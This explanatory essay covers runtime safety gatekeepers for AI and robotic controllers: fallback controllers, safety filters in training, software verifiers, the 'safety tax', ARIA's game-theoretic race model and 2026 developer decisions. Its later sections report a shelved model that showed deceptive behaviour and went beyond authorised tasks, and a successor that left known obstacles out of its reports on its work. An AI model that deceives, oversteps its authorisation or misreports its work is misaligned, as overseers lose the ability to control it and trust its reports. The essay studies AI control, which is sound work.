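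Verifying one version of the steering rule took about 100 minutes on a laptop, so verifying all 24 versions the researchers compared would take about 40 hours if the others took as long. The module also relies on another component, software that estimates how sharply the path bends. If the software averages over a long stretch of path, it can miss a sharp corner and the module may intervene too late, but over a short stretch, measurement noise triggers needless interventions. The researchers chose the long stretch on the real robot.

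In simulation, the module needed to look only one control period (0.05 seconds) ahead, but with that setting the real robot strayed more than 5 metres from its path. When the module looked half a second ahead, the robot stayed within the limit in all 86 interventions with a single fallback, but exceeded it in 3 of 43 interventions with both fallbacks. Jäger and colleagues trace these failures to the module switching directly to the faster fallback.

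Two fallbacks were as safe as one under the model, but on the road the second may have used up some of the accidental margin that had compensated for the model's errors. The researchers made the robot safe in every arrangement by having the module look 0.75 seconds ahead, but this also makes it intervene earlier, which removed some of the freedom they had gained.

In tests on an urban track, the advanced controller was a neural network and the module looked 0.6 seconds ahead. Excluding false alarms at the start and finish, the fallbacks took over once per run on average across three runs, and never for much more than a second. The fallback in the group's earlier design kept control for 12.45 seconds each time. The tracks and controllers differ, but much of the improvement probably comes from a better rule for returning control. The new module returns control as soon as the robot is inside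 a small region around the path where the fallback's stability proof applies.

### Returning control and retraining

A decision module can return control to the advanced controller early without reducing safety, because it still checks every command that controller proposes. Returning control too soon causes another takeover.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) uses this freedom. While the fallback is in control, the paper's module simulates what the advanced controller would do next and returns control if that would not trigger another takeover within a set time. The SOTER drone's rule is more cautious because it accounts for every command the controller could give, including many it never would. The less cautious rule requires extra simulation, which needs access to the advanced controller and a model of the system.

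While the fallback is in control, Phan and colleagues also retrain the advanced controller, a neural network. The network keeps proposing commands, but the system doesn't carry them out. Instead, a simulator predicts the effect of each command, and the training algorithm heavily penalises commands from which the fallback could not have recovered.

They tested this on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 journeys and controlled the rover for about 71,000 time steps, each of which produced one training update. They then ran the network without the fallback from 1,000 starting points. Retraining reduced the number of journeys on which the network tried an unrecoverable command from 100 to 8, and increased the number on which it reached the target from 865 to 970. Even three million extra steps of ordinary training helped less,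 probably because the retraining concentrated on the kinds of situation in which the network had been failing.

They also simulated an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes. The device can't take back an excessive dose, so its fallback is to turn off the insulin pump. The researchers deliberately began with a poorly trained network. It reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 tests at first, and in none after 61 updates.

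*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) combines the same kind of retraining with switching conditions that need little computation, and tests both on a small local power network. In these tests, the module switched to the fallback only shortly before a violation became unavoidable, and retraining was effective in preventing further violations by the neural controller.

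After retraining, the gatekeeper is as conservative as before, but the advanced controller proposes fewer of the actions it blocks. Interventions can also become rarer because the controller has become overly cautious, like the car that always slows early, so engineers need to check that the system gets more done as well. The rover did, since it reached its target more often. Retraining is also risky if the gatekeeper wrongly admits a dangerous command, because the training algorithm will treat that command as acceptable and may reward it.

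### Training with the gatekeeper in place

Developers can train the advanced controller with the gatekeeper active from the start, instead of waiting for takeovers. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under ideal conditions, training this way does not reduce performance in the long run.

Their gatekeeper, which they call a perfect safety filter, replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action unchanged. An action counts as safe only if the next state is certain to lie in the viability kernel, so the filter is both sound and complete. During training, the agent proposes an action and receives the reward for the action the filter outputs.

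Let *φ*(*s*, *a*) be the action that comes out when the agent proposes *a* in state *s*, and let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the immediate reward for an action plus the discounted value of what can follow. The actions that can come out of the filter are exactly the safe ones, so

max over all *a* of *Q*(*s*, *φ*(*s*, *a*)) = max over safe *a* of *Q*(*s*, *a*).

The left side is the best an agent can do with the filter, and the right side is the best it can do by choosing only safe actions. The two are equal in every state, so an agent that learns to do as well as possible with the filter does as well as the best safe policy. Learning methods that converge in ordinary environments of this type also converge here, provided they still explore enough.

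The theorem assumes that the agent starts inside the viability kernel, that rewards are bounded, and that the environment, the rewards and the filter don't change over time. It also assumes that the same filter stays in place after training. A general agent would struggle to meet these conditions, since the world it works in changes and its developer may revise the gatekeeper, as Anthropic has done several times.

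The theorem compares the guarded agent with the best safe policy, not with an unguarded agent that can take risks, so the competitiveness ratio can still be below 1. It also doesn't cover filters that make false rejections. A car trained with the 60-metre rule could learn the fastest approach that respects the rule, but it could not learn to brake at 40 metres. Training finds the best policy that the gatekeeper allows, so false rejections reduce performance only if a better policy would have used the blocked actions.

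Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car in two tasks: reaching a goal without hitting pillars or walls, and driving quickly around a circle inside a walled square. They could not compute a perfect filter because the exact method works only up to about six dimensions, and the car's observations had 40 or more. One of their filters instead simulated the proposed action followed by a learned fallback, and admitted the action if the car could stop within 100 steps. Black-Box Simplex uses a similar check.

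With that filter, the car never broke a safety rule during training. Its final performance matched ordinary training on the goal task and was clearly better on the circle task, where it also learned faster. In ordinary training, each collision ended the attempt, so the car without the filter could not gain from dangerous driving either. The result is good evidence that a fairly permissive filter need not hold back learning, but it doesn't measure what an owner gives up by using one when risky behaviour would improve performance.

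An agent trained this way may keep proposing unsafe actions, since it loses no reward if the filter's replacement action earns the same amount, so the theorem doesn't imply a low intervention rate. Where each takeover reduces value, as in the earlier formula for guarded value, developers can subtract that loss from the reward during training.

The agent may also come to depend on the gatekeeper. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) examines how runtime assurance affects learning agents in simulated tasks, including a pendulum and a docking spacecraft. Phan and colleagues report an extreme case, also with a pendulum. In one training method, they replaced each unrecoverable command with a safe one, and the learning algorithm received only the replacement. In the other, it received the original command with a large penalty.

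They then tested both kinds of controller without corrections, ending each test at the first unrecoverable command. The controllers trained with penalties completed every test. Those trained on corrected commands failed in all 1,000 tests, after about 15 of the 500 steps on average, probably because they had never learned which of their own commands were dangerous.

As long as the gatekeeper stays in place, the only drawback of this dependence is the extra interventions. If somebody bypasses the gatekeeper, the agent could be more dangerous than one that had learned to avoid unsafe actions. Developers who train with a gatekeeper therefore have good reason to penalise unsafe proposals, even though the theorem doesn't require it.

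### Gatekeepers for software

Programmers already work with gatekeepers that check code. The Linux operating system can load small programs, called eBPF programs, into its core, where a mistake could crash the whole computer. A verifier first examines the paths each program could take, and rejects the program if it can't establish that every memory access is safe. It also rejects some safe programs, which programmers often have to rewrite until they pass.

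For example, suppose a program calculates two numbers that always add up to 10 and uses their sum to choose an entry from a table of 16. A checker that records only the range of each number, from 0 to 10, will calculate a maximum sum of 20 and reject the program.

One way to reject fewer programs is to let the verifier do more computation. In 2019, Linux developers raised the number of instructions it may examine per program to one million, so it could finish checking more complex programs. This used more computing time, but the rules stayed the same, so the guarantee was no weaker.

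The programmer can also supply a proof, for instance that the two numbers always add up to 10. The verifier then only has to check the proof, which is usually much easier than finding one. Even an untrusted AI could write the proof, because the verifier checks it. But the proof checker becomes part of the code that everyone has to trust. A mistake in it could admit a dangerous program, while a mistake in the software that searches for proofs would only lead to a rejection.

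The compiler for the programming language Rust will not build a program unless it can establish that the program uses memory safely. Early versions treated a reference to data as active until the end of the surrounding block of code, even if the program never used the reference again, and so rejected many safe programs. A more precise analysis, introduced in 2018, tracks where the program last uses each reference, so the compiler now accepts more programs under the same safety rules.

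Rust also deliberately lets programmers perform some useful operations that the compiler can't check. They do this inside a block marked `unsafe`, where they take responsibility for safety themselves. The mark adds no protection, but it helps reviewers find the lines that need the most attention. Rust's standard library contains `unsafe` blocks, so even a program with none of its own depends on other people having written those correctly.

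### What loosening costs

All of these remedies add computation, delay or trusted code. Loosening the safety requirement often takes the engineer almost no work, which is part of its appeal. In a simulation with seven F-16s, Mehmood and colleagues reduced the required separation from 1,500 feet to 1,000 and then to 500 by changing one number in the decision module. The aircraft avoided collisions at every setting but passed closer together with each reduction.

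A standard definition of a near mid-air collision is two aircraft passing within 500 feet of each other, so the original limit included a margin of 1,000 feet. Reducing the limit to 1,000 feet would have been an improvement based on evidence if the engineers had shown that errors in position, wind and timing could never add up to more than 500 feet. Without that evidence, the change loosens the guarantee, even if no aircraft ever collide.

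The simplest way to reject less is to raise the risk threshold. If the developer raises it from 0.001% per action to 0.01%, the gatekeeper will reject fewer actions, but the limit on the total risk of a 1,000-action task rises from about 1% to about 10%. The actual risk may rise much less, because most actions may be far below either threshold, but the developer can guarantee only the 10% limit.

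Narrowing the specification also reduces rejections, and its effect on safety depends on which rule the developer drops. Dropping the requirement that an agent read back each file it writes probably removes little protection, but dropping a ban on sending customer records to strangers removes a lot. A developer may change the rules and improve the checking at the same time, as Anthropic seems to have done with Fable 5's biology classifier.

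Exempting some users from the gatekeeper can greatly reduce false rejections if a small group, such as biologists, receives most of them. The gatekeeper stays the same for everyone else. But the guarantee no longer covers the exempt users, so the developer has to trust the identity checks, the users' intentions and the security of their accounts.

Rust attaches its exemption to a piece of code instead of a person. A gatekeeper for agents could similarly let an authorised person take responsibility for a single rejected action, with a permanent record of who approved it and why. This would interrupt people more often than a general exemption, and they might start approving requests without reading them. But an approval for one action can't remain in force after the reason for it has gone, whereas many machine guards in German factories stayed bypassed after the reason for bypassing them had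 gone.

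## Would competing developers adopt a strict gatekeeper and keep it?

Even a well-designed gatekeeper will make some false rejections, and a developer that accepts the resulting losses may have to compete with others that don't. Researchers call these losses a safety tax, or alignment tax.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) defines the safety tax as the cost of ensuring that a system is safe, which need not be money and is often lost performance. The higher the tax, the stronger the incentive to proceed unsafely. The paper's extreme example is a rule against building AI more capable than the systems of 2010. Those systems could not cause a catastrophe, but developers would gain so much by breaking the rule that many probably would.

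Competition can cause harm even if careful developers keep their gatekeepers strict. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that developers who spend less on safety may improve their systems faster. Others may then cut back on safety to keep up. If they don't, the least cautious developers may end up with the most powerful systems.

The pressure on developers to reject or drop a strict gatekeeper depends on how much it reduces performance and how close the race is. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models a race in which better performance makes a developer more likely to win, and spending on safety reduces the risk of a disaster that harms everyone. If safety reduces performance only slightly, the developers in the model stay safe even when they are evenly matched. A developer with a large enough lead can also stay safe and still win. A low competitiveness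 ratio is therefore most harmful when rivals are close.

### Spreading the cost of proofs

In reply to the safety tax argument, Dalrymple and colleagues say that guaranteed-safe AI may become cheaper with use. Developers have to pay for a thorough set of tests again with each new AI system, which tempts them to skip some. They can reuse safety specifications and verification methods, so verifying the next system could cost much less. Dalrymple and colleagues claim this only for some approaches, and for most of the costs rather than all of them.

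We can test the reply by separating the costs. If *F* is the cost of building the specifications and tools, *N* the number of systems that use them, *m* the cost of verifying one more system, *R* the competitiveness ratio and *V* the value that one system would deliver unguarded over its lifetime, then

cost per system = *F*/*N* + *m* + (1 − *R*)·*V*.

Suppose the tools cost $100 million, each verification costs $1 million, and each system would be worth $500 million without a gatekeeper. At a competitiveness ratio of 0.9, the gatekeeper reduces each system's value by $50 million through rejected work and other lost performance. If only one system uses the tools, the total cost is $151 million. If 20 systems share them, the cost falls to $56 million each, which still includes the full $50 million loss in value.

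*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) divides this problem into implementation competitiveness (how hard a safe system is to build) and performance competitiveness (whether the finished system can compete). In their reply, Dalrymple and colleagues answer the first question well but leave the second mostly open.

Reuse could help indirectly, because a shared world model that many teams improve should produce fewer false rejections. But progress in AI increases what a developer loses by guarding a system. Suppose a system spends 10% of its time under a fallback worth 60 an hour, and its advanced controller is worth 100. The guarded system is worth 96, or 0.96 of the value of the advanced controller alone. If the next advanced controller is worth 200 and the fallback stays the same, that ratio falls to 0.93, and the hourly loss rises from 4 to 14. A more capable AI may also do things that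 the old world model doesn't cover, so some of the work of building the model has to be redone.

### ARIA's model of the race

In his original thesis for the research agency ARIA, Dalrymple used game theory to ask when rivals would both choose a safe design despite its drawbacks. In his model, two players each choose either a safe design or a mainstream one. Choosing the safe design means using superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees, for as long as it takes to end the period of acute danger.

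Winning the race with a mainstream system is worth 1 if there is no accident, and an accident leaves both players with 0. The assumed chance of an accident is 50% with a mainstream design and 0.6% with a safe one. A player who loses to a mainstream rival gets 10% of the winner's value, while one who loses to a safe rival gets at least 99%, because Dalrymple assumes that a safe design would share its benefits. If one player chooses a safe design and the other a mainstream one, the safe player wins only 5% of the time.

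The remaining quantity is *α*, the share of mainstream value that a safe design delivers. Dalrymple assumes that the restrictions last *T* years, during which the safe design delivers a share *α*₀, and that it delivers full value afterwards. Later years count for less, by a discount factor *γ* per year. This gives

*α* = *γ*<sup>*T*</sup> + *α*₀(1 − *γ*<sup>*T*</sup>).

He sets *γ* at 1/1.0533, based on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate at the time. For a successful programme, he assumes *T* is 10 years and *α*₀ is 16.9%, which makes *α* about 66%. The table shows the resulting value to a player.

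| | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Player chooses mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

The 0.51, for example, comes mostly from winning 95% of the time and avoiding an accident in half of those cases.

With Dalrymple's other assumptions fixed, *α* determines what kind of game the players are in. Below about 28%, both players prefer that both choose mainstream, which game theorists call deadlock. Between 28% and about 51%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would be better off if both chose safe, but each does better by choosing mainstream whatever the other does. Above 51%, it is a stag hunt, in which a player does best by choosing safe if the other does too, and by choosing mainstream otherwise. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates the difference with nuclear weapons, where building them may be a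 prisoner's dilemma and deciding whether to use them may be a stag hunt.

Cooperation is possible in a stag hunt but not guaranteed, because two players who distrust each other will both choose mainstream. With the values in the table, a developer does better by choosing the safe design only if its rival is at least 57% likely to choose it too.

The model's result depends surprisingly little on whether the gatekeeper is useful, because most of the value comes from the years after the restrictions end. If *α*₀ were zero, so that the safe design delivered nothing for ten years, *α* would still be about 59% and the game would still be a stag hunt. A longer restricted period would change this.

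| Restricted period | *α* if the safe design delivers nothing until then | Smallest *α*₀ that gives a stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 59% | 0% |
| 15 years | 46% | 9% |
| 20 years | 35% | 23% |
| 30 years | 21% | 37% |

Dalrymple writes in his summary that less than 15 years and more than 5% of the value would be enough for a stag hunt. This is slightly too generous by his own formula, which gives a limit of about 14 years at 5%. His chart description in the accessible edition of the thesis instead lists at least 50%, but by the formula that much is needed only if the restrictions last almost forever.

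The gatekeeper's usefulness still affects how much the players have to trust each other. With a ten-year period and a gatekeeper that delivers nothing, a player needs to be about 70% sure that the rival will cooperate. If the gatekeeper sacrificed no usefulness, 28% would be enough. A less conservative gatekeeper therefore makes an agreement easier to reach, even where it doesn't change the type of game.

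The result also depends on how dangerous the players think mainstream AI is. Dalrymple chose 50% to represent minimal confidence either way. At an *α* of 66%, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the players put the chance of an accident below about 34%. If they put it at 10%, the safe design would have to deliver at least 91% of mainstream value to prevent this. Developers who disagree about the danger may therefore be playing different games, and the more optimistic ones will be harder to persuade.

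### Firms that lose customers week by week

The model describes two patient players who make one decision for a decade or more. Governments negotiating a treaty might resemble these players, but a company whose customers can change supplier next week does not.

The 59% that remains when the gatekeeper delivers nothing all comes after year ten, so a company that has gone bankrupt by then gets none of it. A company that survives may still discount future income much more heavily than the 5.33% a year used in the model. At 20% a year, *α* falls from 66% to 30%, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The safe design would then have to deliver about 41% of mainstream value from the start to restore the stag hunt, so the gatekeeper's usefulness matters much more for firms than it does in the original calculation.

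Small losses of customers also add up. A developer that loses 1% of its remaining customers each week has lost 41% of its original customers after a year. Its managers can stop this without abandoning the gatekeeper by raising the risk threshold a little whenever sales are poor. The model doesn't include this middle option.

Trust is also harder with more rivals. If a single mainstream developer is enough to spoil the outcome, the 57% is the required probability that all the rivals choose safe. If five rivals decide independently, each would have to be about 89% likely to choose safe.

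Repeated decisions can also support cooperation, because firms can respond to what their rivals do. Suppose a developer gains $1 million a week by secretly loosening its gatekeeper while its rivals stay strict. Once the rivals notice, they loosen theirs too, which leaves the developer $0.5 million a week worse off than if everyone had stayed strict. If they notice after four weeks, the developer's losses cancel its $4 million gain after another eight weeks. If they take two years to notice, that takes another four years. A developer that expects quick detection therefore has much less reason to cheat, although rivals can't easily see from outside that a gatekeeper's threshold has changed.

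### ARIA's change of course

ARIA had intended its machine-learning project to answer the objection that provably safe AI could not compete on performance. The project would test this directly by training a controller for a complex system in simulation. The controller was supposed to have verified safety bounds and outperform uncertified alternatives.

The agency cancelled the £18 million project in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected. He thought that they would soon have many of the capabilities the project was meant to develop, and that the agency would probably not have chosen any of the applicants. The cancellation ended one of the few planned attempts to test how well a guarded controller performs, but given these reasons,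 it isn't evidence that such a controller performs badly.

In May 2026, ARIA published a new thesis by Nora Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as programme director. She writes that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The £18 million has gone to tools for mathematical modelling and verification.

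Verified software avoids much of the performance loss a gatekeeper causes. If an AI agent writes a firewall and the proof fails, the agent can revise the code before anyone uses it. Once the proof succeeds, the firewall runs without a checker that might reject its actions. An agent that negotiates with suppliers can't verify all its work in advance. ARIA's new focus may therefore bring verification into use sooner, but it leaves open whether a general agent could compete if a strict gatekeeper checked its actions.

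Ammann still lists runtime assurance systems, which combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup, among the programme's possible applications, for example in energy and transport. She also hopes that working examples will change what developers and regulators believe is possible. In the model's terms, such examples could reduce the estimated cost of a safe design, although a demonstration on a power grid would provide little evidence about a general assistant.

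### How developers behaved in 2026

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that developers in the race between the United States and China are choosing to minimise the alignment tax, and cites laboratories that shut down their safety teams. Closing a team is only indirect evidence, since the work may continue elsewhere in the company. Developers' decisions about their most valuable models are more informative, and in 2026 some of those decisions supported the paper's argument while others counted against it.

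In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable. Semafor reported that the company dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change shows how hard it is to keep an unconditional commitment when the race is close, which is also when *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* predicts the most pressure. It doesn't prove that Anthropic had stopped caring about safety, because a developer in a stag hunt would also make safety conditional on what rivals do.

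In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that each company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development in September, all within nine hours of each other.

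Later that month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company's own testing revealed more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model, and a tendency to go beyond authorised tasks without checking back. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said there is a trade-off in "anything regarding safety and alignment".

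OpenAI's decision to scrap GPT-6.1 is the best evidence that a developer will sometimes accept a setback for safety, but the setback was limited. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, between two and seven weeks after GPT-6.1 was due. The decision may also have been good business, because customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did.

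It is less clear whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 had failed. The safety report quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that GPT-6.2 did about as well as the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. One reason OpenAI gave for holding back GPT-6.1 was that it communicated poorly about its work. GPT-6.2 may still have been much better than GPT-6.1 in this respect, but the comparison with GPT-6 doesn't show whether it was.

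UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic also accepted a delay, postponing the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen its safeguards. The company announced the delay less than two weeks after its stock market debut, when investors might have been expected to object. Smaller research projects continued, which will make up some of the lost time.

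Unlike a delay, a gatekeeper would keep costing a developer money for as long as it was in place. Even if a six-week delay cost a developer all its income for that period, a gatekeeper that reduced income by 10% would cost as much after 60 weeks. Real delays cost less, since the developer can keep selling its older models. Developers have shown that they will accept occasional delays under competition, but this doesn't establish whether they would accept a permanent loss of performance. Anthropic's strict filters on Fable 5 are a closer comparison, and the company kept them but made them less restrictive for biology.

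### What would change the incentive

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that competition doesn't always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the value of reliable systems can change the outcome. It adds that these effects have to be shown in the particular setting.

A binding rule would help most directly, because it could make the mainstream design unattractive even to a developer that distrusts its rivals. In Dalrymple's table, a player who expects the rival to choose mainstream gets 0.28 by doing the same and 0.08 by choosing safe. A penalty on mainstream of more than 0.20, a fifth of the value of winning the race, would make safe the better choice. If regulators caught only half the violations, the penalty would have to double.

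Developers have asked for rules. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, and a 60- to 90-day pause before a developer uses a new model to build the next one. He argued that only a law could make every company comply. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, notes that the companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, but that there were still no new laws or real enforcement.

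The same article quotes David Sacks, a technology adviser to the president, who called the proposal "regulatory capture". He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs but companies that make small custom models can't. His objection partly applies to gatekeepers too. If tools cost $100 million, a developer with 20 systems pays $5 million per system, while a developer with one system pays all of it. ARIA's plan to release its tools as open source would reduce large developers' advantage, and regulators could exempt models that pose little danger. But safety advocates warn that small models can also be dangerous, especially if people can download them and remove the safeguards.

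A rule that only requires a gatekeeper would leave developers free to install a lax one. Regulators would also have to approve the risk threshold, the specification and the world model, and outside auditors would have to check that the developer kept to them. Amodei proposes that independent evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees. These evaluators could notice a changed threshold within days, so a developer would have less time to benefit from loosening it secretly.

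Proofs could make such audits easier. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that parties who hardly trust each other can still check a certificate, and compare this to nuclear treaties, which several countries ratified partly because each could verify what the others were doing. Ammann points out that the auditor also needs good reason to believe that the proof applies to the system the company actually runs. A perfect audit can solve a stag hunt by showing each player that the other is safe, but in a prisoner's dilemma it has to come with penalties, because a player who knows that the rival is safe still gains by choosing mainstream.

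Liability would make developers pay for harm to other people, which they otherwise have little reason to count. After the San Francisco power cut, for example, Waymo bore hardly any of the harm from stopped cars. Suppose a gatekeeper costs its owner $6 million a year and prevents an accident that would otherwise have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of doing $10 billion of harm. On average, it prevents $10 million of harm a year. A developer that expects to pay for only a tenth of that harm would save $1 million a year from the gatekeeper and would remove it, while one that expects to pay for all of the harm would keep it.

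Liability encourages a developer to keep the gatekeeper only if the developer can pay the damages. A company worth $5 billion can't lose more than that, so the gatekeeper saves it at most $5 million a year, and the company would do better without one. Compulsory insurance could help when damages exceed what the company is worth. But the worst accidents in Dalrymple's model leave both players with nothing, so liability adds no deterrent there. There is little direct evidence so far of how liability affects AI developers' choice of safeguards.

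Finally, customers might pay for the guarantee. With a competitiveness ratio of 0.9, a buyer would have to value the guaranteed system's work about 11% more than an unguarded system's to make up for the lower performance. At 0.62, Soteria's ratio on long tasks, the premium would have to be about 61%. Operators of power grids or medical devices might pay that much, because one failure can cost them more than years of lost performance.

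Ammann's best example is the HACMS programme of DARPA, the American defence research agency. It showed that formally verified software, such as the operating-system kernel seL4, could withstand sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. This suggests that a customer with a lot to lose may pay for proofs, although, unlike a gatekeeper, such software doesn't reject useful work.

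The market for general AI looks different now. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2, it told business customers that the model followed directions more closely and that it beat Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. A developer whose gatekeeper made its model slower or less capable would do worse in that comparison unless the test also counted unsafe actions as failures. Soteria's monitor did well on customer service tasks partly because breaking the company's policy often meant failing the task. If buyers tested general agents this way, developers would have a commercial reason to keep a good gatekeeper, at least against harms that buyers themselves would suffer.
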